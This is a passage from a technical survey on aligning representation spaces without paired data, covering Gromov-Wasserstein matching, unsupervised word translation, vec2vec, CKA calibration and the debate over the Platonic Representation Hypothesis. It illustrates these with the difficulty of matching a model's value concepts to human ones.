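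For text and images, the correlation rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. In small systems, some wrong matchings scored higher than the correct one. Adding a third system helped most when there were few concepts, because a wrong matching that fits text and images by chance is less likely to fit sounds as well.

The score was much less sensitive to small mistakes. Exchanging two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16 per cent on average, while exchanging concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31 per cent. That is reassuring for a child learning words, because taking a pear for an apple is a sensible mistake, but less so for value concepts. If a matching swapped fairness and equality, its score might hardly change, but a system that pursued one instead of the other could behave very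 differently.

Roads and Love showed that the information needed for a match is present, but they didn't search for the match. They already knew the correct match and sampled others around it. A search has to start without that knowledge, and 300 concepts can be matched in more than 10^614 ways. Roads and Love's main image system also relied on human labels of each picture's contents, although a version built from the pixels alone still matched text fairly well.

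### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Gromov-Wasserstein matching turns the search into a single optimisation problem. Facundo Mémoli developed it in 2011 for comparing shapes. Let $D^A_{ik}$ be the distance between concepts $i$ and $k$ in the first system and $D^B_{jl}$ the distance between $j$ and $l$ in the second. The task is to find the table $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\big(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl}\big)^2P_{ij}P_{kl}.$$

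$P_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $i$'s weight that goes to concept $j$. In the simplest version, each of the $m$ concepts in the first system has a weight of $1/m$, and each of the $n$ concepts in the second must receive a total of $1/n$. If $i$ goes to $j$ and $k$ goes to $l$, the formula penalizes any difference between the distance from $i$ to $k$ and the distance from $j$ to $l$.

For dog, wolf and car, the formula gives 0 for the correct matching. Swapping dog and wolf changes one distance from 5 to 6 and another from 6 to 5, so the formula gives 4/9, or about 0.44. The formula never compares points across the two systems, so the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. But this version must assign all the weight, so it would match truffle to something even if the other system had nothing like it. The formula also tends to have many local minima, where no small change improves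 the matching even though a much better one exists.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Matching each concept separately becomes expensive with the 200,000 words of a typical word-translation test. Conneau and colleagues instead looked for a single matrix $W$ that rotates the whole cloud of English vectors onto the cloud of, say, Spanish ones. They started with adversarial training, which sets two learners against each other. One is a small network called the discriminator. It receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped English word instead of a real Spanish one. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce

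$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{English}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(\text{Spanish}\mid y_j),$$

which is low when its estimates are right. Training also adjusts $W$ to reduce the same expression with the two labels exchanged, which is low when the discriminator is wrong. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the two clouds overlap. After each update, a correction keeps $W$ close to orthogonal.

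The clouds can overlap without each word landing on its translation, and rare words have unreliable vectors. The second stage therefore uses the rough map to make a dictionary from the most frequent words. The team kept the pairs in which each word was the other's nearest neighbour by CSLS (the score that corrects for hubs), then fitted a new map to them by Procrustes.

For English to Spanish, the adversarial map alone correctly translated 75.7 per cent of test words. Refinement raised this to 81.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.4 per cent for a map fitted on a real dictionary of 5,000 words. The team suggests that the refined map did so well because it could use more word pairs than the dictionary contained. For English to Russian, though, the refined map scored 44.0 per cent, below the 51.7 per cent for the map fitted on a real dictionary.

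Adversarial training gives different results from different random starts, so researchers have to choose between runs. Choosing the run that translates a test dictionary best would require matched examples. Conneau and colleagues instead translated the 10,000 most frequent words and measured how close, on average, each mapped vector was to the vector of its predicted translation. In their experiments, this average closeness rose and fell with true accuracy.

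Most of those experiments used Wikipedia, whose language editions cover many of the same subjects. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) tested the adversarial method on embeddings trained mainly on web pages and news. They ran it ten times for each language pair and counted a run as a success if it translated more than 5 per cent of test words correctly. With the better of two settings, it succeeded nine times for English and German, six for English and Spanish, three for English and Italian, and never for English and Finnish.

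Their own method starts by listing each word's similarities to all the other words in its language. They don't know which entries in an English list correspond to which entries in an Italian one, so they sort each list from lowest to highest to make the lists comparable. If the two spaces had exactly the same shape, a word and its translation would have identical sorted lists. In practice, the lists for "two" and the Italian "due" are similar, while the list for "cane" (dog) is different. Pairing words with similar lists gives a first dictionary.

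Only 0.52 per cent of this dictionary's translations from English to Italian are correct, but the map it produces is better than chance. The average cosine similarity between known translations is 0.112 with this map, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted on known pairs. Presumably the mistakes pull the map in many different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct and nearly correct pairs pull it in a similar direction.

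The program then alternates between fitting an orthogonal map to the current dictionary and using that map to make a better dictionary. This process tends to get stuck on a poor solution, so Artetxe and colleagues added randomness. Each time the program makes a dictionary, it ignores a new random selection of the similarities, about 90 per cent at first and fewer as the map stops improving. It also uses CSLS, without which accuracy fell to zero.

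All ten runs succeeded for all four languages. Average accuracy was 48.1 per cent for English to Italian and 32.6 per cent for English to Finnish, while the best earlier methods with a 5,000-word dictionary scored 45.3 and 32.9. Starting from a random dictionary never led to a useful map. The method therefore needs some signal in the relations between words, but it can start from a very weak one.

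### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates whole-text embeddings from one model's space to another's without matched examples. This is harder than aligning the vocabularies of two languages, which share many concepts, because two collections of documents may not have a single sentence in common. The researchers were interested in security, since someone who stole a database of embeddings from an unknown model could translate them into a familiar model's space and work out what the documents were about.

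Vec2vec uses a third space between the two models. Each model has an input adapter, a small network that carries its embeddings into the shared space, and an output adapter that carries vectors back out. Call the input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$, the output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the network that processes vectors in the shared space $T$. To translate from model 1 to model 2, we apply $A_1$, then $T$, then $B_2$. Using $B_1$ at the end instead should return the original embedding. In symbols,

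$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1,$$

and $F_2$ and $R_2$ do the same from model 2's side.

Training combines four losses, which are penalties for different kinds of failure. The adversarial loss works as it does for words, except that discriminators check the vectors in the shared space as well as the final translations. The reconstruction loss penalises $R_1$ and $R_2$ for failing to return an embedding to where it started. The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a round trip through the other model's space:

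$$\mathcal L_{\text{CC}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert F_2(F_1(x))-x\rVert^2+\mathbb E\,\lVert F_1(F_2(y))-y\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over embeddings $x$ from model 1 and $y$ from model 2. A round trip can succeed even if the translation is wrong. If $F_1$ sent every text about cats to the place for dogs, and $F_2$ sent it back, the loss would be 0. The fourth loss is for distance preservation, and it is meant to keep the relations between embeddings the same after translation.

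In one test, embeddings translated from the GTE model to the GTR model had a top-1 accuracy of 0.91, meaning that the nearest real embedding to the translation was the correct one for 91 per cent of texts. Removing any one of the distance-preservation loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced top-1 accuracy to 0.00.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, with no passage shared between the two models. Both sets came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On new passages from that collection, top-1 accuracy for five text models ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, with 8,192 candidates for each translation. The scores between three of the models are weaker evidence, because all three are built on the same base network, BERT, and their original embeddings could be matched almost perfectly without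 translation. Between models with different base networks, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, while vec2vec scored at least 0.82.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching had a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 on those pairs, even though it was given both models' embeddings of the same texts.

Performance varied much more on unfamiliar text. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 on tweets and from 0.01 to 1.00 on medical records. The lowest figure came from translating GTR's embeddings into the space of another model, E5. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target was almost the same on medical records (0.82) as on familiar text (0.83), but top-1 accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.01. Medical records probably resemble one another so closely that a translation can be near the right record and still be nearer to hundreds of others. The same could happen with value concepts, which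 may all lie close together in a space that also contains animals, tools and cities.

The method needs a lot of data. With a million GTR embeddings but only 10,000 from GTE, top-1 accuracy was 0.01, and with 50,000 from GTE it was 0.81. Training is also unstable. Of fifteen runs with different random starts, all training a translator between the same two models with different base networks, only three reached 80 per cent accuracy within the fixed training time. For the main results, the team kept the best of several runs.

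### Simpler versions and other spaces

Neither the neural adapters nor the adversarial training turned out to be essential. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced them with a single, nearly orthogonal matrix. The method first divides each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, on the assumption that both collections contain the same broad themes. It then matches the cluster centres by finding the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

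$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)},$$

where $S^A$ and $S^B$ are the tables of cosine similarities between centres in each space. This is a close relative of the Gromov-Wasserstein problem, but with 20 points instead of thousands it takes only seconds. Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, so that one bad result does little harm.

The matched centres then serve as anchors. The method describes each embedding by its similarities to these anchors and pairs it with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other space with the most similar descriptions. Procrustes analysis then fits a first map to these approximate pairs, and repeated rounds of matching and refitting improve it.

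Using the same five models and the same collection of questions and answers, Dar got top-1 accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00. Translations from E5 to GTR scored 0.96, compared with the 0.82 that Jha and colleagues reported. A run used 60,000 sentences, including those kept for testing, and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics chip. The high accuracies are good evidence that the models' spaces are close to rotated copies of each other, at least for this kind of text. Dar didn't test tweets or medical records, where vec2vec had its worst results.

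The linear method also works between people. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied it to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They built a space for each person from that person's scans alone, using only photographs that nobody else in the study had seen. For each pair of people, they fitted ten possible rotations from different random starts. They chose between these rotations without matched examples by checking whether going from one person's space to a second and then to a third gave the same result as going directly from the first to the third.

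They then tested the maps on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the map picked out another person's response to the same photograph 78 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent by chance. Procrustes with matched photographs scored 88 per cent. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, applied directly to the test responses, scored 46.5 per cent, so although it failed on text embeddings, it doesn't always fail. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to combine several people's judgements into one human space, though people may agree less about fairness than about what a photograph shows.

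Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, align two spaces without matched examples. They rotate one cloud of points until its dense regions lie over those of the other, try 50 random starts and keep the rotation with the best overlap. To test a rotation, they used it to pass the output of one image classifier's early layers into the later layers of another. On handwritten digits, the combined network was 96.6 per cent accurate, compared with 96.8 per cent for a rotation fitted on 1,024 matched images. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object, the figures were 31.2 and 34.5 per cent. For word embeddings and for CLIP, a model that combines images and text, the method often still needed some matched examples.

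Jha and colleagues treat vec2vec's success as support for a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects that hypothesis, partly on the grounds that reality, or its statistics, is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is an objection to one explanation of why the spaces are similar, not to the translations themselves.

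*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a more limited claim about networks that learn from pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing. A network trained on images and another trained on text learn the same representation up to a rotation if both kinds of data describe the same world and the pairs in each link the same states of that world. If each pair is a single observation and a corrupted copy of it, the representation depends on the kind of data. Whether a rotation exists therefore depends on what each system learned from. A language model learns about unfairness from text, while people also learn about it from being treated unfairly, so there is no guarantee that a rotation maps one's space onto the other's.

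### When several matchings fit equally well

Even two spaces with exactly the same shape can be impossible to match by shape alone. Suppose that a model has four value concepts, with kind at (2, 1), honest at (−2, 1), cruel at (2, −1) and deceitful at (−2, −1), and that people's concepts have the same arrangement. Kind is 2 from cruel, 4 from honest and 4.47 from deceitful. Each of the other concepts also has one neighbour at each of these distances. Four matchings keep every distance the same:

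| Matching | kind | honest | cruel | deceitful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | kind | honest | cruel | deceitful |
| Left–right reflection | honest | kind | deceitful | cruel |
| Up–down reflection | cruel | deceitful | kind | honest |
| Half-turn | deceitful | cruel | honest | kind |

The up–down reflection translates the model's kindness as human cruelty and its honesty as human deceit. Its Gromov-Wasserstein cost is 0, the same as for the correct matching. Exchanging only kind and honest raises the cost to 3.06, so the measure does detect ordinary mistakes. The other methods can't rule out the reflection either. All four concepts have the same sorted list of distances, so the first step of Artetxe and colleagues' method can't distinguish them. A discriminator receives the same cloud of points whichever matching produced it. The reflected map also passes the cycle-consistency test,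 because reflecting the points twice returns them to their original positions. Allowing only rotations would exclude both reflections but leave the half-turn, which matches kind with deceitful.

ABSURDIST can distinguish some concepts that have the same set of distances by using the matches between other concepts. Here the other concepts are just as ambiguous, so only its random starting scores could break the tie.

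Real systems have many more concepts, and the extra ones usually break the symmetry. If fair is added at (0, 3) in both spaces, without a label, it is 2.83 from kind and honest but 4.47 from cruel and deceitful, which rules out the up–down reflection and the half-turn. The left–right reflection, which swaps kind and honest, is still possible. If fair were at (0, 0.1) instead, it would be 2.19 from kind and 2.28 from cruel, and a small difference between the model's space and the human one could make the wrong matching fit better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues likewise suspect that the shape of a space helps with matching only to the extent that it lacks symmetry. Value concepts could be difficult to match because so many of them come in opposites.

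In the four-concept example, knowing that the model's "kind" matches the human "kind" leaves only the first row of the table. One known pair can also help when the data are noisy. When ABSURDIST matched fifteen concepts with 0.6 per cent noise, it got 31 per cent of them right on average. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it one correct pair. Fixing that pair alone could have raised the average to at most 35.6 per cent, but the improvement was much larger because each correct match helps to identify others. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that, with very few known pairs, their method translated English words into French better when it could also use the shape of the two spaces.

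A wrong pair narrows the possible maps just as much as a correct one. If a researcher mistakenly tells the program that the model's "kind" matches the human "cruel", only the up–down reflection remains, and it still fits every distance perfectly.

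## What do similarity scores such as CKA show, and are models converging?

A similarity score such as CKA sums up in one number how alike two spaces are. It can't translate concepts from one space to the other, and a matching that confuses kindness with cruelty but keeps every distance the same would get a perfect score. Similarity scores still supply most of the evidence on whether separately trained models become more alike as they improve. If models were converging on the way people represent the world, human counterparts for their concepts should become easier to find with each generation.

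### Three ways to score two spaces

The best-known score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. To compute the linear version, we run the same $n$ inputs through both networks. We put the first network's embeddings in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the second's in the rows of $Y$, then subtract each column's average. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

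where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read this. For each network, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as two long vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares two tables. Its score is usually a rank correlation, like the one Roads and Love used to match text and images, so only the order of the distances between inputs matters.

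Neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses even less information. For each input $i$, let $A_i$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first space and $B_i$ the same set in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert .$$

Choosing a similarity score means deciding which differences between spaces to ignore, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) explains. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space doesn't change CKA, RSA or neighbour overlap. Shifting it doesn't affect CKA, but does affect the other two if they use cosine similarity instead of ordinary distance. Changing the distances while keeping their order leaves rank-based RSA and neighbour overlap the same but can lower CKA. Some older measures also ignore any invertible linear transformation, including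 uneven stretching. The survey reports Kornblith's objection that such a measure treats almost any two spaces as identical when there are more dimensions than inputs.

A high score can hide the difference that matters most. Take the four value concepts from the earlier example, with kind at (2, 1), honest at (−2, 1), cruel at (2, −1) and deceitful at (−2, −1). The second number separates good from bad. Suppose another network lacks it, so that kind and cruel are both at (2, 0) and honest and deceitful are both at (−2, 0). Then

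$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top Y=Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{256}{16.49\times16}=0.97 .$$

The second network makes no distinction between kindness and cruelty, yet RSA with ordinary distances still gives 0.87. Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is a perfect 1, because in both spaces the nearest neighbour of "kind" is "cruel" and the nearest neighbour of "honest" is "deceitful".

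The scores also don't show which of the model's concepts correspond to which human ones. The researcher has to supply that pairing, and the scores can be perfect even if it is wrong. For example, suppose the researcher swaps "kind" with "cruel" and "honest" with "deceitful" when matching the model's concepts to the human ones. All three scores are still exactly 1, because the swap is the up–down reflection, which preserves every distance.

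### How high unrelated spaces can score

A CKA of 0.5 sounds like moderate agreement, but two spaces with nothing in common can reach it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that results from shuffling one network's inputs at random, so that they no longer match the other's:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

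Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th main direction of a space. The participation ratio (PR) is the number of directions the embeddings effectively use. It is 50 if they vary equally along 50 directions and 1 if they vary along only one. For random data with $d$ dimensions, PR is about $nd/(n+d)$, so the chance level of CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the number of dimensions.

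| Inputs | Dimensions | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Unrelated random embeddings have a high CKA score when they have many dimensions, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each input has a large dot product with itself and small ones with the other inputs, so both of the dot-product tables that CKA compares have a strong diagonal, which raises the score. Real embeddings usually vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. This lowers the score expected by chance, but that score still differs from model to model.

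Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Comparing two 30-layer networks this way gives 900 chances of a high score, and larger models tend to be wider and deeper. A plot of similarity against model size can therefore slope upwards even if larger models are no more alike than smaller ones.

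To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one network's inputs many times and compute the score after each shuffle. They set a threshold $\tau$ that the score exceeds by chance at most 5 per cent of the time, then rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20. If the reported figure is the best over all pairs of layers, the search is repeated in each shuffle so that the threshold accounts for how much choosing the best pair raises the score.

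Even after calibration, a few inputs or directions can dominate CKA. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* lists causes of misleading scores, including outliers and the tendency of many embeddings to point in roughly the same direction. If one input is extremely far from the others in both spaces, its dot product with itself is larger than every other entry in both tables of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 however the other inputs are arranged.

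*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this when comparing image and text models. Three directions carried 80 per cent of CKA's weight. The RSA score between the two kinds of model was 0.75 with those three alone and 0.55 with all directions included. Each model arranged the remaining directions consistently, so they weren't noise, but the two kinds of model arranged them differently. In the example of the four value concepts, the distinction between good and bad was a weak direction of this sort.

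### The evidence for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows. The team gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer to choose from.

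Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbours. They then ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, and measured the average fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours that the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, though well above the chance level of 0.01. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

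Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of data. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the error left after the best rotation, the strength of the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models therefore matched more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not much more closely in how far apart the inputs are. They proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods.

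You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison varies two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. For a global score that also ignores the size of distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. The share of links common to two models' trees rose with capability, even after calibration. Requiring the shared links to have similar lengths weakened the agreement and flattened the trend, for both trees and neighbours. On this account, models are coming to agree on relations across the whole space but much less on distances.

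A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In tests by Shi and colleagues, these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by vision and language models, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement. The remaining links agreed more than chance predicts, but their agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

Koepke and colleagues suspected that 1,024 images were too few. If a collection contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in any reasonable model. With millions of images, a vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. The team kept the original images and captions as queries but searched much larger collections for their neighbours. With 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model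 and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When only the single nearest neighbour was counted, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

With 15 million items, the overlap expected by chance is below one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 still reflects some shared structure. Ten neighbours also cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. The overlap stayed stable when $k$ was 1 per cent of the collection. Vision and language models group items into similar broad categories but differ in which items are closest within them.

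Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for another set of images, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, their RSA scores were 51 to 58 per cent of those between two vision models.

They also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. It didn't on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, where models better than those in the original study matched the vision model no more closely than the earlier trend would predict for considerably weaker models. The trend partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability.

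The disagreement over fine detail is discouraging for value concepts, since fairness, equality and desert all belong to the same broad category.

### What counts as agreement

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict partly because they require different amounts of agreement. If two spaces have the same distances, they also have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, they have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but none of these implications holds in reverse. In its idealised form, the Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances, but its main evidence comes from comparing neighbours, which is a much weaker test.

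The team repeated the collection-size test with sets of 256 to 16,384 images. With $k=10$, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Some of that decline occurs because the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection, as Koepke and colleagues had also recognised. But copies of one language model trained from different random starts hardly lost any overlap, so a larger collection doesn't always lower the score much.

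Calibration has a complication of its own. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses, and when researchers report the best pair of layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level. In some model families this threshold grows with size at least as fast as the real score does. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families:

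| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They then compared fixed layers, either halfway through each network or at the end, instead of searching for the best pair. With the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, calibration no longer changed the sign of the trend in any family. The CKA trend could therefore have disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' work because of how they combined layers, and whether models are converging globally remains open.

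The evidence for a trend is also fragile. Two of the four families contain only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant result. Normalising the embeddings differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, which had held up under every previous correction.

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which transformations count as leaving it the same. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test inputs also matters. Captioned pictures are good for testing whether models agree about dogs and cars, but even a very high score on them would be weak evidence that the models agree about fairness.

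### When separately trained models must agree

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. Imagine a world of separate events, which each kind of data records without losing anything. A network learns to distinguish events that occur close together from events paired at random. Under ideal training, the dot product of two events' embeddings becomes

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c,$$

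where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two events occur together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so a network trained on images and one trained on text end up with the same dot products, up to the constant. Their spaces then differ by no more than a rotation or reflection.

The assumption that no information is lost is very strong. Huh and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become.

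The theorem about pairs of views in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give both views similar embeddings, while a further rule keeps the embeddings spread out so that they don't all become identical. If $g_1(z)$ and $g_2(z)$ are the image and the text that record state $z$ of the world, the theorem concludes that

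$$f_1(g_1(z))=Q\,f_2(g_2(z))$$

for every state, with the same rotation or reflection $Q$ throughout. It assumes a finite number of states, an observation that always identifies its state, perfect training, and training pairs that link the same states equally often in both kinds of data. The training problem must also have only one best solution, apart from rotations.

Li (2026) argues in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this last assumption is the weak point. The paper on JEPAs describes the ideal training pair as two observations of one scene. If each observation identifies its state exactly, such a pair links a state only to itself, so training doesn't push the network to place any two different states close together.

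Suppose there are three equally likely states and the embedding is a single number. One network could give the states the values 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and another could give them 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Both solutions are perfect, because each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and both views of a state always get the same value. Yet the correlation between the two sets of values is 0, and it stays 0 if the sign of one set is reversed, which is the only rotation or reflection available in one dimension.

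With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the family of perfect solutions has 436 degrees of freedom, and rotations account for only 28 of them. Li accepts that the theorem can hold if pairs link different states in a suitable pattern, as neighbouring moments in a video might. He adds that the theorem still doesn't cover the paper's caption experiments, a gap the paper acknowledges, because a caption describes only part of an image.

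The experiments are still informative about training. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same scene, reached a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with a vision model on the original 1,024 images, compared with 0.154 for the best ordinary language model tested, which had 72 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to next-token prediction, which uses two parts of one document as a pair, so the network also learns features such as the writer's choice of words, which have no equivalent in a picture. Li agrees that the paper's bound on the effect of such features still holds despite his objection, but the bound can show only that two spaces must differ, not that they match.

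Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, study next-token prediction directly. They invented pairs of languages whose sentences are generated by a tree of rules. Both languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules and symbols. The best possible predictor of the next symbol must infer the hidden upper levels from the symbols so far, then work back down. The theory therefore predicts that the representations of a sentence and its translation will be most similar in a network's middle layers, and that languages with more rules in common will have more similar representations.

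Small transformers trained on these languages behaved roughly as predicted. The similarity appeared even between two models that had each learned only one of the languages. However, the similarity was in which representations lay near each other. A single model represented both languages along the same directions, so that a classifier trained on one would work on the other, only if the training text contained enough sentences that mixed them.

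Training details can also prevent agreement on distances. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite amount of data they tried. With the penalty, agreement became reliable at 4,096 examples. In another idealised model, two networks with different training objectives learned the same order of distances given enough data, but the distances themselves differed. For eight test inputs, the order matched in none of 96 pairs with 268 million examples and in 94 of 96 with 17 billion.

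A single function that converts all the distances could easily correct a difference of that kind, but real vision and language models differ in less regular ways. Shi and colleagues fitted a function that could change the distances in any way that kept their order. At the median, it explained only about 0.1 per cent of the disagreement beyond what a straight-line fit had explained. Most of the rest comes from differences in which things are closer together.

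### Does the shared structure come from the world or from people?

Models might have similar representations because people made all their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that text, pictures and recordings all reflect patterns in human experience. Cameras usually record the light that human eyes can detect, often from human eye level, and image compression discards details that people wouldn't notice. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could also push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

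Words for things that don't exist support this view. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese translation has the corresponding neighbours. Since there are no real dragons, the similarity must come from the stories people tell about them.

Other results suggest that human data isn't a complete explanation. Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages, using no human text. Models trained separately on two of these languages still developed similar neighbourhoods, because the languages had rules in common. This doesn't settle whether the similarity between models trained on ordinary data comes from the world or from human experience of it, since that experience is itself partly a product of the world.

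*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also describes an experiment by Cichy and colleagues that compared brain activity in humans and macaques viewing the same 92 pictures of objects. The patterns of similarity between pictures were correlated across the two species, so at least some of the structure isn't unique to human brains. However, macaques are closely related to humans, and people chose the pictures.

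Data made by people does not guarantee close agreement between models either. People took the photographs and wrote the captions in the original Wikipedia set, but the vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues tested organised them differently in detail. The experiments with JEPAs kept the texts and the type of network the same and changed only which texts were paired for training. In nearly all of them, pairing texts about the same scene led to closer agreement with vision models. Agreement therefore depends on how a model learns from human data as well as on where the data came from.

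A cleaner test would use data whose source is known. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests using simulated worlds, where researchers control the underlying facts and can check whether separate models recover them. It also suggests comparisons across cultures and species. If models trained on a simulated world with unfamiliar physics and no human descriptions still matched one another closely, human data couldn't be the cause.

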